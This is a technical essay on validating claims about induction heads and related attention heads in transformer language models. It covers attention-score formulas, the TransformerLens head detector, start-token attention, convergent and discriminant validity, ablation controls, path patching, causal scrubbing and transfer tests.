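In a block of length $P$ shown twice, the previous-token target is 1 position back, the duplicate-token target is $P$ back and the induction target is $P-1$ back. If $P=2$, the previous-token and induction targets are the same. In the sequence a b a b, for example, the first b is both the token before the second a and the token after the first a. No scoring formula can separate a previous-token head from an induction head on this sequence, because both attend from the second a to the first b.

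The same problem occurs in ordinary text. In a list such as "red, blue, green", with one token per word, the token after the first comma is "blue", which is also the token just before the second comma. Lists like this therefore raise a previous-token head's induction score.

At any single block length, a fixed-distance head can score as well as an induction head. With blocks of 50 tokens, for example, a head that always attends 49 positions back gets a perfect induction score. Varying the block length, as Bansal and colleagues did, distinguishes the two. Over all lengths from 40 to 60, the fixed-distance head would attend to the target at only one of the 21 lengths and average about 0.05, while an induction head would still score 1.

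Training on ordinary text is unlikely to produce a head that attends exactly 49 positions back. Such a head is much more likely in small models trained on repeated blocks of one length, because attending a fixed distance back solves the whole task.

Placing repeats at random positions also works. In the sequence a b c a d e b, the induction target is two positions back from the second a but four back from the second b, so no fixed distance reaches both targets. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* uses a training task in which the position of the matching item is random. With a context of eight items, a fixed distance reaches the correct item one time in seven.

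The task also prevents other shortcuts. No marker distinguishes the matching item from the others, and its successor is random, so the model can't find the item by its appearance or memorize pairs. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* warns that if the matching tokens come from a small fixed set, a model can learn to match only those tokens. A score that uses the same few tokens in every test would not reveal this limitation.

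Natural text can also supply irregular spacing. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* uses the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", in which "Dursley" splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". Two second-layer heads attended from later occurrences of "D" to the first "urs", and from later occurrences of "urs" to the first "ley". The researchers identified this pattern by looking at plots, which is reasonable for a small model but impractical for a thousand heads.

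Scattering single repeated tokens breaks up the long matches that a repeated block provides. A head like L5H1 in GPT-2 small, which mostly needs two matching tokens, would then lose much of its score for a reason unrelated to distance. Repeating phrases of several tokens at random places avoids this problem.

### What the score divides by

The scores in the table count only query positions that have a target. The source code in TransformerLens' *Head Detector* (2025) divides by all of a head's attention instead. Each of the nine positions in the example contributes one unit of attention, so the divisor is 9. The perfect induction head has targets at only four positions and attends to [BOS] at the other five, so it scores 4/9. The perfect previous-token head scores 8/9.

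For a block of length $P$ after a start token, the two maximum scores are

$$\frac{P}{2P+1}\quad\text{for induction},\qquad \frac{2P}{2P+1}\quad\text{for previous-token}$$

The two scores approach 1/2 and 1 as the block gets longer. A researcher who applied a cutoff of 0.5 to both would accept a good previous-token head and reject a perfect induction head.

The detector has an option to exclude [BOS], which sets the attention to the start token to zero before dividing:

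| Invented head | Score applied | Default | [BOS] excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Previous-token | 0.89 | 1 |
| Duplicate-token | Duplicate-token | 0.44 | 1 |
| Induction | Induction | 0.44 | 1 |
| Fixed-distance | Induction | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Resting | Induction | 0 | Undefined |

The fixed-distance head now scores below the induction head, because it also attends from the first d back to the first a, which an induction head would not do. In practice the gap is too small to help much, since the fixed-distance head would score 0.98 with a block of 50 tokens.

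The undefined entry comes from dividing zero by zero. A real head always puts a little attention on tokens other than [BOS], which can be worse because the score is then defined but misleading. Suppose a head puts all its attention on [BOS] in the first copy, and 99% on [BOS] and 1% on the induction targets in the second. It scores 0.004 by default but 1 with [BOS] excluded, the same as a perfect induction head. Reporting both scores would prevent the confusion.

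TransformerLens offers a second measure, which adds up the differences between a head's attention and the template, divides by the number of positions and subtracts the result from 1. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. With [BOS] excluded, the resting head scores 0.56 for induction on the example sequence. Its attention to the start token no longer counts against it, so its only errors are the four missed targets, and $1-4/9=0.56$. The resting head, which does nothing, therefore scores higher than a perfect induction head does on the same measure with [BOS] included (0.44).

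A sound formula can still give wrong scores if the surrounding code has a mistake. If a user passes the 2025 version of the detector a list of sequences and the name of a head type, the function calls itself once for each sequence but doesn't pass along the user's options. Someone who asked to exclude [BOS] and average over ten random sequences would get 0.44 for a perfect induction head instead of 1, with no warning. Scoring one sequence by itself and then as a list of one would reveal this error, but feeding invented attention patterns straight to the code that compares grids would not.

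### Attention that rests on the start token

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 at every position, so when the head has nothing useful to add, it attends to the start token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* describes this as an approximate "no-op" and cites a finding by Barbero and colleagues that the start token receives almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3 405B.

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) measured attention in GPT-2 small. On ordinary text, the induction heads L5H1, L7H2 and L8H1 put 79% to 97% of their attention on the start token. Li also tested a start token followed by a random block shown twice. During the first copy, the attention of induction heads still stayed on the start token, but during the second, they put 84% to 93% of it on the induction targets. An induction score computed on ordinary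 text therefore depends heavily on how often the text repeats itself.

Li also shuffled the attention weights at each query position among the positions the head could attend to. This keeps a head's attention as concentrated as before but destroys any pattern in where it goes. Li used the shuffled weights as a baseline for other measurements, but they would also work as one for head scores. On average, a shuffled head would get an induction score of about 0.14 on the nine-token example and 0.01 on a repeated block of 50, so a score of 0.1 is above the baseline only on the longer sequence.

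Another way to deal with resting attention is to weight it by how much the head reads from each position. If $v_j$ is the value vector, the information that the head takes from position $j$, the value-weighted attention is

$$w_{i,j}=\frac{a_{i,j}\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\sum_k a_{i,k}\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

where $\lVert v_j\rVert$ is the vector's length. Suppose that a head puts 90% of its attention on [BOS], where the value vector has length 0.1, and 10% on the induction target, where it has length 1. The products are 0.09 and 0.10, so the target's share rises from 10% to 53%.

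Value weighting goes back to Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), who pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a head's output depends on the size of the vectors it reads as well as on the attention weights. Earlier studies of BERT, a Google language model, had reported strong attention to special tokens such as separators. When Kobayashi and colleagues included vector size, they found that those tokens contributed little to the output. Feucht and colleagues used value weighting in their matching scores for the same reason.

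Weighting attention by value-vector length can also make a token count for more than it would by attention alone. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors than other tokens. An attention weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

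Value weighting doesn't fix the score of 4/9. The weighted shares still add up to 1 at each query position, so a perfect induction head that rests on [BOS] throughout the first copy still puts five of its nine units there. Counting only query positions that have a target does fix it. Value weighting helps when a head divides its attention between [BOS] and a target at the same query position. Like excluding [BOS], it can give a high score to a head whose total output is tiny, and it doesn't measure which tokens the output promotes.

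### Which earlier copy a head attends to

A block shown twice gives each query position one induction target. With more copies, a single number can hide large differences between heads. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Head | Attention across the earlier copies |
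|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly to the latest |
| 4 | About equally to all |
| 6 | Mostly to the first |
| 7 | To all, including tokens around the target |

If heads 1, 4 and 6 put all their attention on induction targets, a score that adds up attention across the earlier copies would give each head a 1. According to the TransformerLens documentation, its default measure has this limit and gives the same score for a split of 0.2 and 0.8 as for 0.5 and 0.5. The split doesn't affect the prediction while every copy is the same. But if "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" early in a text and "Potter" later, head 6 would tend to attend to "Dursley" and head 1 to "Potter".

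Head 7 raises a different problem. A head that divided its attention equally among the earlier copy of the current token and the tokens on either side of that copy would get an induction score of 0.33. A head that attended to the induction target a third of the time and was otherwise inactive would get the same score. Computing the duplicate-token score as well would distinguish the two heads.

Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the order of the tokens in the third copy. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it, even though it contained the same tokens. In another test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each one three times, in random order. Most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the same version than to copies of the other versions. Head 7 attended evenly to all versions during the first three blocks and mainly to the matching version after that,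 which Saanum and Schulz interpret as a sign of learning within the prompt.

A simpler explanation may account for much of this. A head that matches two or more tokens instead of one will ignore a scrambled copy because the preceding tokens differ. Some of the even attention in the early blocks is also unavoidable, because the first time a version appears, there is no matching copy to prefer. Either way, the standard test would miss these differences because it repeats the block exactly.

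A separate score for each earlier copy would show which copies a head attends to. A researcher could check these scores with three more invented heads, one attending only to the latest copy, one only to the first, and one equally to all.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that validating a test requires showing both that different methods of measuring the same trait agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different traits do not agree too closely (discriminant validity). They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and listing all the correlations in one table.

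In one of their examples, from research on animals, hunger measured by an obstruction box correlated at 0.48 with hunger measured by an activity wheel. But hunger and thirst, both measured by the wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as closely as repeated measurements of either one. The wheel readings depended more on the wheel than on the drive they were supposed to measure.

For attention heads, the traits would be mechanisms such as induction and previous-token attention, and the methods could be attention scores, measures taken from the weights and ablations. Each correlation would run across all the heads in a model:

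| Mechanisms | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | Prefix-matching score and the trace from the weights |
| Different | Same | Prefix-matching score and previous-token score |
| Different | Different | Previous-token score and the trace for induction |

Campbell and Fiske require the correlations in the first row to be clearly above zero and higher than those in the other two rows. They also expect the correlations between mechanisms to follow the same pattern whichever method is used.

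A head's attention weights from each token sum to 1, so a high induction score rules out a high duplicate-token score. A low correlation between the two scores is partly a result of this constraint, and using attention scores alone would make the mechanisms look more distinct than they are. Using ablation alone would make them look less distinct, because removing a previous-token head can reduce performance as much as removing the induction head that depends on it.

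Feucht and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7b come close to the pattern Campbell and Fiske described. Each patching score correlated with the corresponding attention score, while the two patching scores showed no positive correlation with each other, so the methods agreed about each kind of copying and distinguished the two kinds. But even the stronger correlation, 0.63 for token copying, accounts for only 40% of the variation, so the attention score is a poor substitute for patching for judging a particular head.

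Two measures can also agree closely across all heads but disagree about the top ones. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared two measures of how strongly an earlier head feeds a later one. One was the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced, and the other was based on the overlap between the directions the earlier head writes to and the directions the later head reads from. For connections to the later head's keys, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.84 across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation was −0.11. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation by itself, but the disagreement still matters because researchers choose heads from the top of such lists.

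Wang and colleagues had listed L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small. After recomputing the duplicate-token scores, Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced L0H10 with L0H5, which had the highest score. The two lists don't have to match, because Wang and colleagues looked for heads that helped complete sentences with two names, and a head can attend strongly to repeated tokens without contributing to that task.

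### A favorable verdict on induction heads

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about neural network circuits, applies these ideas to interpretability. Its unsigned *Case Study* on induction heads calls them arguably the strongest mechanistic claim in the field and rates the claim "Triangulated", meaning that several methods with different weaknesses support the same mechanism.

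Attention patterns, weights and ablations all support the two-head mechanism in small models. The case study also includes the prediction that an induction head should attend to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. This would rule out a duplicate-token head, which attends to the copy itself.

The evidence that the tests can exclude neighboring mechanisms is much weaker. The case study includes a table modeled on Campbell and Fiske's, but its entries are the words "High" and "Low" instead of correlations. The table compares induction heads only with "non-induction" heads, which are defined as heads that fail the tests for induction, so the low entries are almost guaranteed. It has no separate entries for previous-token and duplicate-token heads, which are the most likely to be mistaken for induction heads.

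The case study also reports that removing non-induction heads has no significant effect on copying. But it describes induction elsewhere as a mechanism that breaks if either the previous-token head or the induction head is missing, and a previous-token head is a non-induction head. In the programmer's experiment, removing early heads did nearly as much damage as removing the induction heads. The case study lists control of confounding factors as "not directly tested" and treats this as a gap in reporting, but it is a gap in the evidence because the score can mistake one head for another.

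According to the case study, a copying score cleanly separates induction heads from the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the heads that copy without performing induction, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small or most of the heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* (2026) defines the score as

$$\text{CopyScore}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t\in V}\frac{C_{t,t}}{\max_j C_{t,j}}$$

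where $V$ is the vocabulary and $C_{s,t}$ is the amount by which attending to token $t$ raises the logit of token $s$. The formula uses nothing from the QK circuit, so it can't show whether a head attends to the induction target.

An invented head reveals another problem. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, x and y, with

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows that attending to x raises x by 1 and y by 2, so this head doesn't copy x properly. It still scores a perfect 1, because the formula divides each diagonal entry by the largest entry in its row. This tests whether attending to x raises x more than attending to y does. Dividing by the largest entry in the column would test whether attending to x raises x more than it raises y, and would give this head a score of 0.75.

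The verdict also conflicts with the project's own rules. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, a claim can't be rated above "Proposed" unless researchers stated in advance what result would refute it, including the measure, the cutoff and the data. According to *Construct Validity*, no published circuit paper is known to have done this. By that standard, induction heads would be only "Proposed", along with claims that have far less support. The favorable verdict seems more reasonable than the rule. The verdict's rank is also unclear, since Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4* puts "Triangulated" above "Mechanistically supported", while *The Five Validity Types*, also from Mechanistic Validity, puts it below.

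The verdict is best read as support for the mechanism's existence. It gives little reason to trust a particular score on a new model, because a score can detect a real mechanism poorly. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* makes the related point that a reliable measurement, one that gives the same result every time, can still measure the wrong thing. The off-by-one script would have done this.

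According to the same page, circuit research rarely reports false alarms, meaning heads a method picks out wrongly. False alarms matter because the heads researchers look for are rare. Suppose five of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are induction heads, and a score detects all five but also passes 5% of the rest. The score would pick out about 12 heads, seven of them wrongly. Invented heads can show which neighbors cause false alarms, but only among the kinds the researcher thought to include.

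## Testing whether the detected heads play the claimed role

Even a sound score does not establish a head's causal role. Ablation, the simplest causal test, can show that a head does something useful. More specific tests can rule out particular neighboring mechanisms.

### Removing a head and choosing the controls

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) removed the head with the highest induction score from each of eight small models and measured how much worse the model became at a synthetic copying task. For comparison, Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP in the same layer and each of 24 random heads. Positive numbers mean damage. The last column shows how many standard deviations the highest-scoring head's effect was above the average for random heads.

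| Model | Top induction score | Head removed | MLP removed | Compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
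| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

All eight heads scored far above the 0.011 expected by chance, but only three caused clearly more damage when removed than random heads did. In the other five models, removing the MLP had a larger effect than removing the head.

Redundancy probably explains much of why removing a single induction head can have little effect. The programmer's ablation of GPT-2 small did great damage by removing five strong induction heads at once, but removing only one leaves the other four in place. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that it isn't an induction head.

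The comparison with random heads also depends on how much the random heads matter. Removing the top head did 15 times as much damage in Pythia-70M as in Pythia-410M, but it stood out less from removing random heads. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so the 24 controls may well have included previous-token heads. With 24 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04. All three heads that stood out had this p-value, but Saldaña Ulloa did not correct for testing eight models.

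Removing an MLP can cause general damage because an MLP is much larger than a head and processes every token, so the MLP results don't show that MLPs perform induction. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how general such damage can be, using six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters. They used two automatic methods to find the heads and MLPs that contributed most to the right answers. For most tasks, removing these components did more damage than removing the same numbers of random heads and MLPs.

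Removing the components found for a different task did nearly as much damage as removing those found for the task itself. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method and 5.4 with the other. The sets for different tasks overlapped heavily, and most of the shared components were MLPs. Many components in these sets were important for every task, but the comparison with random components had made each set look specific to its task.

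A good ablation therefore needs a second control, a task that shouldn't depend on the heads. For this control, Saldaña Ulloa measured how much worse Pythia-160M predicted illegal strings of letters than real words. Removing the top induction head barely changed this gap, from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte. The same ablation hurt copying far more than removing random heads did, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop in copying.

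### Groups of heads that focus on the same texts

Removing heads one at a time can miss a group that shares the work. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, proposed groups from the heads' activity and then tested them by ablation:

1. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight of every head at one query position.
2. A head counted as focused on a text if this weight was above the head's own median.
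3. A clustering method grouped heads that tended to be focused on the same texts.
4. Xu removed one group and compared the damage with that from removing five random groups of the same size.

The first step doesn't specify a target position, so the method could in principle find mechanisms nobody has named, but Xu used existing labels, such as "previous-token head", to choose among possible groupings.

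| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, induction prompts | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, induction prompts | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, texts used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| OLMoE, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 |

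Xu concluded that the groups in the first four rows passed, the second only weakly. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. The heads in its group were related more closely than chance would explain, but the group failed because removing it improved the model's predictions.

A group of heads can pass an ablation test without being induction heads. The five OLMo heads that mattered on induction prompts are all in the first layer and attend to their own position, so they are not induction heads. The model was also poor at the task before the ablation. It got 1% of the prompts right, and its loss was 9.47, compared with 10.8 for guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens. Without the five heads, the loss was 11.33, which is worse than guessing, so the ablation must have damaged something more basic than induction.

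The Pythia result on ordinary text depends on the choice of measure. The loss hardly rose, but the correct token's logit fell by 3.00, which was 52 standard deviations below the random groups. Xu suggests that later layers made up for most of the damage and recommends the logit as the main measure. A simpler explanation follows from the definition of the loss, where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$:

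$$\text{loss}=\log\sum_t e^{z_t}-z_{\text{correct}}$$

If the second term fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by about 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore a shift that the correct token shared with its competitors, which doesn't affect probabilities. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads matter, but the drop in the logit greatly exaggerates how much. Wang and colleagues used the difference between two logits, which a shared shift doesn't change.

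Xu also removed heads at earlier stages of training. At step 512, the heads that Xu classified as previous-token heads in the finished Pythia 1B already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them did not hurt predictions. Perhaps no later head used their output yet, since Yin and Steinhardt found strong induction heads in Pythia models only from about step 1,000.

### Replacing attention with an idealized pattern

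Ablation removes everything a head does. To test a claim about where a head attends, researchers can keep its OV circuit and replace only its attention weights with weights computed from a rule. For an induction head, the rule puts all the attention on the token after the earlier copy of the current token, or on the first token of the text if there is no earlier copy. The share of the head's contribution that the rule recovers is

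$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's loss under that condition. If the loss is 3.00 in the intact model, 3.40 without the head and 3.14 with the rule, the rule recovers 65%.

Adam Scherlis used this test at Redwood Research. His rule for the previous-token head recovered almost everything, but his two rules for the induction head left about 25% of its contribution unexplained. That remainder comes from attending in ways that neither rule describes. For example, the head might favor some earlier copies of a token over others, or match tokens that are similar but not identical.

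The test is most informative when a researcher also tries the rules for neighboring mechanisms. For example, a duplicate-token rule would make an induction head copy the current token instead of the next one, so it should recover little or even make the loss worse than removing the head does. Ablation can't separate the two labels this way.

The rule replaces the QK circuit, so the test can't show how the head finds its target. A head that uses information from previous-token heads would give the same result as one that uses a position pointer. On random tokens, a fuzzy head could also do as well as a literal one.

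### Path patching and causal scrubbing

To test how a head finds its target, researchers can change the information that reaches it. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* turns a claim about a circuit into a list of paths from the input tokens to the output. The test runs the model on one text, but every path missing from the list carries information from an unrelated text. If the list is complete, the loss should stay the same for every token. The share explained is

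$$1-\frac{\text{average of }|L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{intact}}|}{\text{average of }|L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{intact}}|}$$

where the baseline sends information from the unrelated text along all paths through the induction heads.

The researchers, also at Redwood, applied this to a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They started with the textbook circuit, in which an induction head's queries and values come directly from the tokens and its keys come from the previous-token head. The claims about values, queries and keys explained 64%, 49% and 53% respectively when tested separately, but only 28% when tested together.

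Another Redwood group tested what appears to be the same model with causal scrubbing, which also allows claims about which inputs are interchangeable. If a claim implies that an activation is the same for two texts, the test replaces one text's activation with the other's and checks whether the model still performs well. For example, if a previous-token head attends one step back regardless of the text, its attention pattern from another text should work equally well.

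Both groups improved the explanation in similar steps:

| Explanation of the induction heads | Path patching | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 28% | 35% |
| Also allow for first-layer processing of the matching tokens | 49% | 62% |
| Also allow matches on up to three tokens | 55% | 76% |
| Final version | 74% | 89% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. The causal scrubbing experiments used only tokens after which induction tends to help, and compared average losses, so improvements on some tokens could cancel out damage on others. In an example of such an improvement from the path patching paper, a text mentions "Newport Folk" and then "Newport Jazz", and the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" the second time. A patched model that is worse at induction gets a lower loss on "Jazz". Under path patching, this difference is a failure to reproduce the model, but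 in an average loss it would count in the explanation's favor.

The two heads may still be induction heads despite the unexplained remainder. Part of it arose because one of them also seemed to copy tokens that often recur in a text, whatever the current token was. When the researchers allowed for this "parroting", the share explained by path patching rose from 55% to 74%. Induction and parroting both copy earlier tokens, so a copying score can't separate them.

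The causal scrubbing experiments also showed, unexpectedly, that the induction heads' queries depended on three first-layer heads that often attended to earlier copies of the current token. These three heads would score well as duplicate-token heads, and removing them would probably hurt induction, but unlike in the position-pointer route, their output carried no information about the repetition. The model doesn't add position information to the residual stream, so all copies of a token have the same vector in the first layer, and a head writes the same thing whether it attends to an earlier copy or to its own position. When the researchers treated the three heads as if they always attended to their own position, their account of the queries still recovered 97% of the loss difference, compared with 98% when they left the heads unchanged.

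A patch tests different things depending on what replaces the original input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* illustrates this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small completes with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to one head's input lowered this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model detect that a number is present but doesn't carry its value. For induction, a replacement with the same tokens in a different order would similarly test whether a head carries information about which token followed which, not just which tokens are present.

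A high share explained shows that the listed paths are enough to reproduce the behavior, but other paths may also contribute. Suppose five similar heads all promote the right token, and any three are enough for a confident prediction. An explanation that lists only three of them could then score close to 100%.

### Moving a head's output to another prompt

A head may be necessary for a task without carrying anything that would work in another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested four properties that are easy to confuse:

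- Necessity means that removing the head damages the task.
- Decodability means that a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which computation the prompt asks for.
- Repair means that restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
- Transfer means that moving the output to a prompt for a different computation makes the model perform the original one there.

Quirke looked for these properties in three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using tasks with arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The clearest example is adding and subtracting clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing five heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, which made it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the output of the most important of the five, a first-layer head, repaired 82%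 of the damage when done throughout the prompt but only 6% when done just at the answer.

Quirke tested whether the head signals addition or subtraction, as these results might suggest, by moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making it 3.4 times as likely. But in a control where both prompts required the same computation, the corresponding rise was 1.338, or 3.8 times. The control patch couldn't have worked by changing the computation, so the first result is no evidence that the head carries "add". The head's output probably carried more general information about the prompt.

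The other cases were similar. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that repaired between 82% and 104% of the damage when their output was restored in the same prompt. None passed the transfer test, because the patch either had almost no effect, moved the answer in the wrong direction, or did no better than the controls.

Quirke leaves open whether the heads carry a reusable computation. The full transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task, and didn't include MLPs. It is also unclear whether the method would detect such a computation if a head had one. The method detected a known function vector, which raised Qwen's success from 27% to 80% on prompts that didn't specify the task, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained to add and subtract, a patch overrode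 the instruction in one of three training runs, succeeding 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random patch. In the other two runs, the model didn't form a suitable representation to transfer.

Some attention heads pass a test of this kind. Yang and colleagues changed a model's answer from "pen" to "hat" by moving these heads' outputs from a prompt with a different rule. An ordinary induction head should not be expected to behave like this, because its output promotes a particular token and doesn't specify how to find one. Moving its output to another prompt would mostly promote the old prompt's token. To test the mechanism by transfer, a researcher should instead move the mark that the previous-token head leaves. The experiment with "ninja" and "pirate" in GPT-2 small did this, and the prediction followed the mark.

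### Tests on models with known circuits

It is hard to check whether an explanation that passes these tests is the true mechanism, because nobody knows the complete mechanism of an ordinary language model. Some researchers therefore test their methods on models that contain a specified circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten such models, along with four tasks for which other researchers had found circuits in ordinary language models.

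One study examined faithfulness, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's output when a test replaces every signal from outside the circuit. The researchers altered known circuits by swapping some connections for others, keeping the size the same, and then compared circuits in pairs. One circuit counted as better if it more often gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. To measure this agreement, they always replaced outside signals with signals from other prompts.

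Even when the faithfulness test used the same kind of replacement, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the model. With zeros as the replacement, the range was 8.4% to 70.2%. In one model, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one, and it agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average than the better circuit. With signals from other prompts as the replacement, the worse circuit scored higher in only 1.1% of comparisons for that model.

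Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to the replaced signals, which put the remaining components in conditions that don't occur in the intact model. They took 100 wrong choices that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one restoration reversed the choice on both the old and the new prompts. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the mistakes, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per case, so it would help to know how often the same search turns a correct choice into a wrong one.

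These results are a reason to be cautious about setting heads to zero, which is what the programmer and Saldaña Ulloa did. They don't mean that most such ablations are wrong, since removing one head disturbs a model much less than replacing everything outside a small circuit.

The standard that Geng and colleagues used also has a limit, because reproducing a model's answers isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind them. In all ten models, one automatic method found circuits that, on average, agreed with the full model at least as often as the known circuit did. In each of nine models, it returned 30 different circuits of the same size as the known one, so at most one of the 30 could match it exactly. Some of the differences may involve connections that have no effect.

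Lists of important heads can also look more reliable than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The top ten heads of two models overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but much less when ties were broken at random. A fixed rule can pick the same tied heads in both models even though they score no higher than the tied heads it leaves out.

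### A hypothetical induction claim

Suppose that head L12H4 in a new model has a prefix-matching score of 0.80 on repeated random blocks of varying length, and a researcher claims that it is an induction head that relies on previous-token heads. The numbers in this example are invented.

The researcher first removes L12H4, and the loss on the second copy rises by 0.90. Removing random heads from the same layer raises it by 0.05 on average, and removing L12H4 has almost no effect on ordinary text without repeated phrases. L12H4 is therefore not idle, and the rise is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. L12H4 is also unlikely to be a copy-suppression head like L10H7 in GPT-2 small, because removing one should usually lower the loss on a repeated block. If the loss had barely changed, the researcher would next have removed all the high-scoring heads and restored only L12H4, in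 case the others were compensating for its absence.

Next, the researcher replaces L12H4's attention with each of three rules in turn. The previous-token rule recovers 2% of the head's contribution, the duplicate-token rule makes the loss worse than removing the head, and the induction rule recovers 82%. L12H4 therefore needs to attend to the induction target, but it could find that target in more than one way.

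Path patching can show whether L12H4 finds the induction target mainly through information about preceding tokens or through a position pointer. When the researcher replaces the information that previous-token heads send to L12H4's keys with information from a different random block, most of the head's attention moves away from the induction target. Doing the same to the information that duplicate-token heads send to its queries has little effect, so the head mainly uses information about preceding tokens.

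The most specific test swaps the marks that record which token came before. In the sequence a b c d a b c d, the first c carries the mark "after b" and the first d carries "after c". The researcher swaps these two marks, but only in the information that reaches L12H4's keys. At the second b, the head should then attend to the first d and promote d instead of c. As a control, the researcher swaps the marks on the first b and the first d. This disturbs the keys about as much but leaves the mark on c in place, so the head should still promote c at the second b. Other induction heads still receive the original marks and may keep the model's final prediction at c, so the researcher has to check L12H4's own attention and output.

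If both swaps work as expected, they support the claim well for random sequences. When the researcher repeats the rule test on novels and code, the induction rule recovers only 30% of the head's contribution. The head must do something else on ordinary text, perhaps fuzzy copying, which the researcher could check by replacing earlier words with synonyms.
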